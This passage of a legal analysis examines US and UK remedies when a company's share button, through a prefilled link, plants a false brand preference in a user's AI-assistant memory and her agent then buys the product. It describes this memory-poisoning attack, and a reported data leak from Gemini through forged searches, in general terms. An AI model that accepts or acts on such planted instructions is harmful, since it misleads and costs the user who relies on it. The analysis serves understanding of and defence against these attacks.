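Ruth can't use the CFAA against her provider for building an assistant that is easily misled, because the act rules out private claims for negligently designed software. The FTC can use section 5. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can treat poor data security as unfair even when outsiders carry out the attack. Hackers in that case had stolen the card details of more than 600,000 hotel customers, which is far more serious than a false preference for oat drinks. The FTC would have an easier case if the provider had broken a promise, such as an advertised claim that only the user controls what its assistant remembers.

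Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical opinion piece, describes a newer FTC proposal, a draft policy statement announced on 1 July 2026. Under the draft, AI developers who steer answers towards objectives users don't expect, without clearly disclosing this, are probably deceiving consumers. The article objects that the draft doesn't identify any consumer who was deceived, and argues that choosing what a model says is editorial judgment protected by the US Constitution.

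A planted preference produces this kind of answer, with an aim the user doesn't know about. But the aim is an outsider's, and the draft is directed at developers who steer answers themselves. A provider that has learned of the planted entries and leaves them in place would be in a weaker position. The provider might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. It is unsettled whether this covers an answer that an assistant composes from such information.

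The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is also investigating AI companies. It opened the inquiry that summer over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the inquiry reportedly includes how the companies handle consumer data.

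None of these reports mentions memory or personalisation. Questions about privacy policies and data handling could extend to these topics, but the reported focus is on agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Ferguson has separately announced a study of personalised pricing, which the Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* describes as covering merchants that set prices using customers' data. The study therefore concerns personalisation by shops, not false entries in an assistant's memory.

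Ferguson has also compared AI agents to tools, arguing that developers who instruct them should be responsible for the resulting harm. With planted data, the same comparison would make the maker of brand X responsible, because it gave the instruction. The provider's fault is that it built a tool that accepts instructions from strangers.

If Ruth lives in California, the state's Consumer Privacy Act gives her the right to have incorrect personal information about her corrected. The act applies to large companies and those that handle many people's data, and its definition of personal information includes inferences about preferences. The provider normally has 45 days to answer a request. If the provider isn't the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the regulations allow Ruth's word to be enough. A provider that doesn't record where a memory came from would therefore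 have little evidence to dispute her request.

The act also requires reasonable security against unauthorised "modification" of personal information, a term that fits a planted line well. But consumers can sue for a security failure only if someone accessed and stole or disclosed certain sensitive data, such as medical information or an account password. Ruth has no such claim over a false preference, even if the provider was careless. Only state authorities can enforce the wider duty. Consumers might be able to sue over a leak through forged searches, as Tenable demonstrated on Gemini, if it exposed the listed kinds of data.

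### Whether the purchase binds Ruth

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. New York has its own statute, and federal law also accepts such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. A user who told an assistant to buy oat drink is therefore almost certainly bound by the order it places.

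The model law lets an individual undo a mistake she herself made in dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. Ruth's mistake lies in her own agent's memory, so this rule does not cover it. The act leaves other errors to general contract law, under which the seller's identity matters. If the maker of brand X sold her the carton directly, she could argue that it caused the mistake by planting the preference, and cancel the order. A supermarket that knew nothing about the button can normally hold her to the order.

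The rules on unauthorised payments don't help her much either.

| Rule | Payment covered | When the payment is unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Debit cards and bank transfers | Another person started it without actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit |
| Regulation Z | Credit cards | Another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit |

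Ruth gave her agent permission to pay, and she received the oat drink. It is also doubtful that software counts as another "person". The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's agent as a tool in a different context. If Ruth's agent is also a tool, she made the payment herself.

Treating the agent as a person wouldn't help Ruth if it paid with her debit card. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives a relative her card and permission to use it is fully liable for what he spends, even beyond what they agreed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting his payments. The commentary does treat a payment as unauthorised when a thief obtained the card by fraud, but the maker of brand X only influenced what Ruth's agent bought and never obtained her card.

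No court seems to have tested any of this on an agent misled by planted data. The answer could change if the agent had no permission to pay, or if a hostile instruction made it send money to the attacker. Ruth could then argue that a stranger started the payment without her authority, and she would have received nothing in return.

A separate rule lets a credit card customer raise some disputes with a shop against the card issuer. It generally applies to purchases over $50 made in her home state or within 100 miles of her home, and only after she has tried to resolve the matter with the shop. A carton of oat drink would be too cheap to qualify. A coffee machine might qualify, but she would still need a valid complaint against the shop. The card networks have their own refund procedures, for instance for goods that don't match their description, but that ground wouldn't cover Brand X oat drink,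 which does match its description.

### The United Kingdom: direct fines and guidance on agents

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies to the company's button. It bans misleading actions and omissions likely to change the average consumer's decision about a transaction. As in EU law, it is unclear whose decision counts. The act also lists practices that are always unfair, including a trader falsely representing itself as a consumer. A prefilled link sends the assistant a message that appears to come from Ruth. If that counted as posing as a consumer, nobody would have to prove an effect on anyone's decision, but the list may cover only what traders tell people.

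The bigger difference is in enforcement, because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. Ruth's own remedies are narrower. Rules kept from the previous law let a consumer cancel a contract or claim a discount after a misleading action, but she has those rights against the business that sold her the product. If the manufacturer misled her, the shop is liable only if it knew or should have known. As in the EU, it would usually be simpler for her to cancel an online order within 14 days.

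The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) makes a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. The CMA guidance is mainly about agents that businesses use on their customers, and it doesn't mention memory or planted data.

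One of the CMA's examples resembles Ruth's assistant. A deal comparison service uses an agent that asks customers for their preferences and recommends matching deals. The CMA expects the service to explain how it ranks results and to act quickly if the agent keeps offering deals that don't match the customer's criteria. Checking for mismatches would not catch a planted preference for brand X, because brand X matches the criteria in Ruth's profile. The provider would also have to check whether those criteria came from her.

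At the end of 2025, the CMA and the UK's data-protection, communications and financial regulators held a joint call for views on AI agents, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*.

### The United Kingdom: data protection and computer misuse

The provider's duties under UK law on accuracy, security, correction and reporting breaches closely follow the EU's. Small claims are possible in principle, because the Court of Appeal held in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) that data-protection claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. But they are hard to combine. The claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), brought for some four million iPhone users, failed because it sought damages without proving that each user had been harmed. That case concerned an earlier data-protection act, but someone suing on behalf of thousands of shoppers who each lost a few pounds would face the same difficulty.

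The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to the company more directly than the equivalent US or EU laws. The Act makes it an offence to do something to a computer that one knows is unauthorised, intending to impair the "reliability" of data or being reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is normally ten years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the data became unreliable, and causing someone else to do the act is enough. The Act therefore still covers the company even though Ruth clicked, whereas her click might put the company outside the law in an American case about access.

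Two older judgments support this reading. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case about an attack on the financial company Bloomberg, the High Court held that adding a bogus email under another person's name impaired the reliability of a computer's data. A memory that records a company's words as Ruth's preference is unreliable in much the same way. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that a computer's owner consents to receiving ordinary email, but not to messages meant to disrupt the system.

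A provider that accepts prefilled links may likewise consent to ordinary requests for summaries but not to hidden changes to memory. Still, the people in both cases did something far more obviously hostile than add a share button to a website. The company could say it believed the provider allowed such requests, making it hard to prove that the company knew it lacked authorisation. Even a conviction under the act wouldn't in itself give Ruth a right to compensation.

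### Who is easiest to reach

In both countries, the likely target of a case is the maker of brand X. The FTC could base a deception case on the button's label and the text in its link, along with evidence, such as a survey, that people would care about the hidden request. It wouldn't need to prove that any assistant stored the entry. The CMA would normally also need evidence of a likely effect on purchases, such as a test comparing an assistant's recommendations before and after the click. A British prosecutor would need evidence of what the company knew, which might come from internal messages. All three would want a copy of the link from before the company removed it.

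A correction is the easiest remedy for Ruth to get from the provider, because she needs little more than the false entry and her statement that it is wrong. A penalty would require proof that the provider's security was unreasonable, which the published attack rates and the existence of working defences could support.

Ruth would find it hardest to claim against the supermarket and the bank, because their records show an order and a payment from her account that she had allowed her agent to make. A log showing that her agent chose brand X because of a stranger's text would help her claim against the company, but it would not normally affect her legal position with an innocent shop.
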